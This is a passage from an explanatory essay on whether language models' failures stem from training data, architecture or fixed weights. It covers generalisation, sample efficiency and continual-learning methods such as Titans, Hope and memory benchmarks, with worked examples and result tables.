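Newer models soon did better. Readers of Sotala's post reported that o3 solved the puzzle by writing a search program and that o4-mini also produced a valid 15-move solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right search but didn't run it, and answered 23. At tic-tac-toe, GPT-5 still lost in the usual way, while its reasoning version blocked the trap and won. Similar puzzles remained hard without tools. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that no model solved a single sliding-tile puzzle when given a list of every legal move at each turn. The models tended to loop or make moves that brought them no closer to the target. There seem to be no published results on these exact puzzles from the models of late 2026, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on Corrêa and colleagues'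 planning tasks suggests they would do much better.

Sotala says in advance that he won't change his mind if models solve his examples, because developers can train on anything he publishes. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes his view hard to test, since he counts every new failure as support and no solved puzzle as evidence against it. One reader, who had also written *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, reminded him of critics' many failed predictions. Sotala answered that the record also fits the opposite reading, since every new model has still failed at some simple things.

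The same reader raised the deeper difficulty that nobody has a principled way to tell which problems are new to a model that has absorbed much of what people have written. The best available remedy is to test models on systems with randomly generated rules, which can't have been in the training text. Sotala said he would change his mind if generalisation started improving with model size at the earlier rate again. During the discussion, he lowered his confidence that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture from about 70% to at most 30%, after considering that they might learn general habits of checking their own work.

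The sliding puzzle is harder than it looks for people, too. One reader solved it using only typed text, without drawing or copying, and kept losing track of the pieces. Another suggested that people know from everyday life that two objects can't be in the same place, whereas a model has to learn this from text. If so, the models' failure might come from missing data, though of a kind that web text never contained.

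Ilya Sutskever, whose early interview supplied two premises of the argument about GPT-3.5, now shares much of Sotala's concern. In November 2025, he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He said a second student, who practises for only 100 hours and also does well, will probably have the better career. He thinks models are an even more extreme case than the first student, because developers collect every contest problem and then generate more. He also said that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but understands what they know more deeply.

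These are an experienced researcher's impressions rather than measurements, and Sutskever also puts some of the blame on the choice of data. He suspects that developers choose practice problems for reinforcement learning with benchmarks in mind, which could make models look better on tests than they are at real work. But if he and Sotala are right about generalisation, step 4 of the argument is much weaker. Although the corpus would still lack the right examples for each failure, all the failures would share a deeper cause, which is how little the model learns from the examples it has.

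### Architecture, objective or optimiser?

A model may need so much data because of how it is trained rather than because of its architecture. Kim and colleagues reduced the need for data by changing only how they trained their networks. Changing the training objective can also help, as it did when Thomm and colleagues used penalties for intermediate results.

Sutskever also suggests training with a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt how well it is going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from an attempt until the attempt is finished and graded. A value function would let it learn sooner, as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. But Sutskever told Patel that training without a value function could achieve the same results more slowly, so he doesn't think the lack of one explains the poor generalisation.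 A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while a model in its first stage of training gets text that has nothing to do with what it still needs to learn.

Architecture affects sample efficiency too, as the experiments on copying and on Canon layers showed. Since some networks need much less data than others, a design that needs less than the transformer may well exist. Byrnes thinks the brain is an example. He says its circuits look nothing like transformer layers, but he also lists differences in how it learns, such as planning with a model of the world and continuing to learn throughout life, so copying the brain's wiring alone might not be enough.

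Experiments could in principle show whether the architecture is the limit. If a new training method gave a standard transformer broad competence from 200 million tokens, the architecture would not be what makes so much data necessary. The architecture would be the limit if every method failed and another network succeeded on the same text. Neither has happened. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most ways of closing the gap would take more computation than leading models use today, which may be one reason developers have usually obtained more data instead.

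### Can developers produce the missing data?

If models keep needing this much data, someone has to supply it. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presented the problem as a debate between two invented characters, a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic calculated that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more data than existed, and said nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities. The believer expected that a model that was right once in a hundred attempts could learn from its successes and improve. The believer turned out to be largely right about mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, but most other work has no such program.

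Forethought expects the need for so much data to slow progress but not stop it. It distinguishes shortages of quantity (more of the same kind of data), quality, and coverage, where the data leave out a skill altogether. Its main hope is that AI systems working on AI research will find a method that learns from as few examples as a person does. Learning methods often transfer well to new tasks, even though trained networks transfer badly. AlphaZero used the same learning method to master both chess and Go, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. With a better method, it would be easy to collect enough data for a new job. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience.

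That plan depends on an algorithm nobody has found, and Forethought admits it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far. It also identifies two problems. Developers can currently improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their work, but nobody can demonstrate work better than that of the best experts, so models would have to produce it themselves. Newly invented techniques would also have little written about them. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it, and they would have learned much less from the original paper alone.

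Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that better sample efficiency wouldn't help with most tasks, because the web has only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Programming is an exception, since programmers leave behind the code itself. He compares learning other work from the web to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap, partly because developers need a way to tell whether the simulated work is good. Even in programming, he notes, maintainers of real software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as whether customers will buy a new product. He concludes that models will learn most jobs only by doing them in the real economy.

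Forethought agrees that models will need real-world data, so the dispute is mainly about how much and how soon. Reed is right that no learner can gain anything from an empty record, but a new negotiator also starts without an archive of negotiations and learns from a small number of real ones. A model that learned as efficiently as a person would need access to the work and some honest feedback, which an employer could provide. But if the model needed thousands of attempts, no employer could offer enough negotiations, and no improvement in web text would make up for the shortage.

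## Can a model with fixed weights keep learning?

GPT-3.5 retained nothing from one conversation to the next, whereas a person who learns from real negotiations still knows the lessons the next day. This weakness looks less like a gap in the training text than any of its others, because no corpus can contain what a user will say after training ends.

### Why nothing carried over

*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* notes that a transformer has no learnable memory of its earlier runs, only the text in front of it. GPT-3.5's weights could have stored more, but OpenAI kept them fixed after training. This was a choice about training and deployment, since the optimiser that trained the model could have kept adjusting them after every conversation. The choice had practical reasons. Each user's separate copy would take up 350 gigabytes at GPT-3's size, and if users shared a copy, one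 user's private details could turn up in another's answers.

The length of the context window depends on the model's design and on memory. GPT-3 has no position vectors beyond its 2,048th token, and storing more text would also have taken a lot of memory. For every token, each of its 96 layers stores a key and a value of 12,288 numbers each, which takes 4.7 megabytes in total at 16 bits per number. After about 74,000 tokens, the keys and values would take up more memory than the weights. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), an essay by the AI infrastructure company Baseten, uses this kind of growth to argue that lasting knowledge has to go into the weights. But newer designs need much less memory. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash uses about 5,300 times less per token than GPT-3.

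### Do new insights have to reach the weights?

Steven Byrnes argued in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020) that fixed weights also limit how far a model can think. He accepted that GPT-3 could quickly adapt its activations, the vectors it computes as it reads, to new text. But he thought this could take it only a couple of steps beyond the concepts in its training data. For example, he expected that a model could learn to use the physics concept of quantum capacitance from many texts that mention it, but doubted that one good explanation would be enough.

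In the discussion of the post, Byrnes considered an invention that requires 500 insights, many of them building on earlier ones. Suppose a model needs 30 of its 96 layers to form a new concept. The other 66 can build on that concept, but for the next word the model may need 30 layers again to reconstruct it. As concepts accumulate, the model runs out of layers. People avoid this by committing each insight to long-term memory, and Byrnes argued that a model would similarly have to move insights from its activations into its weights. As a workaround, he imagined a person who spots the beginnings of an insight in the model's output, writes 20 paragraphs that rely on it, trains the model on them, and repeats.

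The argument is right about depth. Later positions can look up vectors computed at earlier positions, but a concept that took 30 layers to form is available only from layer 31 onwards. A written note can avoid this limit if the idea is easier to read than to work out, as most proofs are. Storing a fact in the weights also doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. In experiments on the reversal curse, GPT-3 couldn't reverse facts it had learned through training, although models do this easily when the fact is in the prompt.

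Byrnes warned in 2023 that he might no longer agree with most of the post, but he has since defended a related claim in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. As one reader summarized it, people leave no record of how their minds change as they learn, so a model can't pick up the process by imitating what they write. The same reader suggested that a model could leave itself notes, for example about where to look first when it next meets a certain bug. Byrnes replied that this wouldn't be "real" continual learning. He argued that a context window lets a model do anything only in the trivial sense that the model could emulate a Turing machine without understanding what the machine is doing. He is right that this ability proves little here. But a note about a bug is useful only if the model understands it, so his comparison doesn't fit the reader's example.

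*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the practical case for notes. It predicts that better memory files and better use of long contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. It also describes the common problem of models bringing up irrelevant notes. Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, kept mentioning one that was at the start of its context, while Claude ignored it.

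### A learning algorithm inside a fixed network

In-context learning can partly substitute for training because attention is a way of fitting data. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attention head performs a form of regression that statisticians have long used. The keys and values in the prompt are the examples, and the head's output for a new query is an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Suppose two examples have the values 7 and 3, and the query's match scores with their keys are 4 and 0. The output is (e⁴ × 7 + e⁰ × 3) / (e⁴ + e⁰), or about 6.9. Adding a third example to the prompt would change the output immediately, with no change to the model's weights.

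The resemblance to training is even closer in linear attention, where the delta rule updates a layer's memory matrix S at each token by one step of gradient descent. The error on one token is ½‖Sk − v‖², where Sk is the memory's output for the key k and v is the value it should return. The gradient of this error with respect to S is (Sk − v)kᵀ, so a step of size β adds β(v − Sk)kᵀ to S, which is the delta rule's update. Such a layer trains a small memory by gradient descent as it processes tokens, while the weights that produce the keys and values stay fixed.

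A model that has acquired in-context learning can sometimes learn from its prompt with far fewer examples than training requires. But it loses what it learned once the text leaves the context window, and problems can arise even before then.

Behrouz and colleagues gave Llama 3 models material on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and asked for translations into English. When the models learned the languages one after the other, their translations were much worse than when they learned each separately, and they relied almost entirely on what they knew from training. Translations declined less in modified versions, in which some weights changed as the model read. The version with the most added levels of memory did almost as well as an ordinary model that had only one language to learn. This approach also beat in-context learning on three tests in which the model had to keep learning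 new categories of text. The developers ran these tests themselves, on fairly small models, and a larger model might handle two languages in one prompt without difficulty.

### What happens when the weights keep changing

Updating the weights can make a network lose what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network with two weights might output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With both weights at 1, it correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). If it is then trained only on the input (1, 0) with the answer 3, the optimiser changes the first weight from 1 to 3 and leaves the second alone, because the second has no effect on this answer. The network then answers 4 for the old input. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, but training on the new example alone doesn't change the second weight.

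*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery of this problem to 1989, long before the transformer, so the problem isn't specific to transformers. Researchers have since developed several remedies. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, which would lead the tiny network to 3 and −1. Other methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or freeze the main network and train a small set of extra weights for each new task.

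Ordinary transformers can learn new facts this way. Inc. Russia reports that developers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested a method called Synapse on invented events set between 2030 and 2035. One language model writes news articles about the events, along with questions and examples of right and wrong answers, and the model being taught trains on all of these. This is close to Byrnes's workaround, with a language model in place of the person. After this training, Llama 3.1 correctly answered 73.67% of questions about the events, compared with 63.32% with one of the best alternative methods. Gemma 3 correctly answered 79.07%, compared with 53.73%. For exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, looking up the answer in a database still worked better. The developers haven't yet tested Synapse as a system that keeps absorbing real news.

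### Memories that update at different speeds

Some researchers have instead changed the network so that part of it keeps learning during use. *Titans* (2025) combines attention over recent text with a small neural network that serves as long-term memory. This network's weights change as the model reads, especially when the text is surprising. A third part stores general knowledge about the task and stays the same whatever the text. The developers report that Titans can work with more than two million tokens. But *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results hard to reproduce, because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

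Behrouz, who also worked on Titans, took the idea further in *Nested Learning* with a design called Hope. In a transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward weights never change after training. Hope adds a chain of feed-forward networks that update at different rates between these extremes. The faster networks soon forget what they learn, but the slower ones keep information longer, so the model can partly recover what a faster one has lost. Hope also replaces attention with a version of the Titans memory that adjusts its own keys, values and learning rates as it processes text.

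| Test | Transformer | Hope |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on language and common-sense tests (1.3 billion weights) | 53.4% | 58.0% |
| Finding the right item among several similar ones in 16,000 tokens | 61.4% | 14.8% |
| Telling odd counts from even ones | 46.4% or less | 100% |

Hope's constantly changing memory helps with the light-switch problem, which is hard for transformers to learn, but it is much worse than attention at retrieving exact details. A version that keeps ordinary attention and changes only the feed-forward networks scored 60.8% on the retrieval test. The new memory may therefore work better as an addition to the transformer than as a replacement.

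The experiments were small. Training the largest Hope model took about 1/400 of the compute used to train GPT-3. The Llama 3 models in the language test had at most eight billion weights. The researchers converted them by letting their feed-forward layers update and training them on another 15 billion tokens. Even with a design like Hope, what a model learns in one conversation carries over to the next only if someone saves the updated memory.

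*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through weight updates may be closer than people commonly assume. Results from late 2026 are intriguing but don't yet show steady learning. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly, without the usual training tools. Its best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. The article also reports that GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%.

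### What products remember, and how well it works

Current products mostly store memories outside the network. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, Claude Cowork and Codex follow predefined procedures for saving memories and reusable instructions, though the model can choose what to save. The surrounding software then puts the relevant notes back into the model's context.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) measured how much such systems gain from experience. In one of its six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. A model that remembers what it finds needs fewer queries for later questions, until a change halfway through makes some of its knowledge out of date. The researchers ran each system with and without its history and calculated the gain as a share of the possible improvement. A system that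 scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

| Model | What it keeps | Share of possible improvement | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its whole history in the prompt | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its whole history in the prompt | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Memories that a program extracts and retrieves (Mem0) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
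| GPT-5.4 | A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than systems built to manage memory. That is true of most such systems, but Mem0 did as well as the full history by this measure. Even the best system missed about three quarters of the possible improvement. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback.

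*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models, also with fixed weights, on 120 professional tasks. Each task has five levels, and a system must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.67% of all levels when it could revise a failed submission once, and completed 28 tasks in full. This sounds like a failure to build on experience, but levels that a system never reached count as failed. The picture is different if we count only the levels it attempted:

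| Level | Tasks that reached it | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 70% |

The pass rate doesn't keep falling as the work builds up, although the tasks that reached the later levels may have been easier. To pass, a submission must meet every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. The benchmark's developers say that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require also testing the system with its memory wiped before each task. They did find that, with the same six models, one agent program (the software around the model) passed 11 percentage points more levels on average than another.

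### Is the architecture to blame?

Step 4 of the argument, which says the shortage was in the training data, is wrong about this weakness. Even with perfect training data, GPT-3.5 would have retained nothing from a conversation after it ended, because OpenAI neither updated the weights nor put earlier conversations back into the prompt.

Whether the architecture is responsible depends on how broadly the term is defined. In the narrow sense, it means the design of the network, including its layers, attention and position encodings. Synapse updated the weights of ordinary transformers, so freezing GPT-3.5's weights wasn't part of its architecture by this definition. Its short context window was partly architectural, but later transformers have much longer ones. In a broader sense, the architecture also includes the rules for what changes while the model is in use. Fixed weights are then a limit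 of the architecture, and Hope is an attempt to remove it.

Training data can still help indirectly, by teaching a model to write better notes or to recognise when a belief is out of date. The failures in *Continual Learning Bench* suggest that current models need practice at both.

Byrnes thinks no amount of note-taking can replace lasting changes to what a model understands. If he is right, this is a more serious problem for a transformer with fixed weights. The obvious test is to give one model the same long series of connected problems twice, once with notes and once with weight updates. Asawa and colleagues' benchmark would suit this test, but they haven't yet tried any method that updates the weights.
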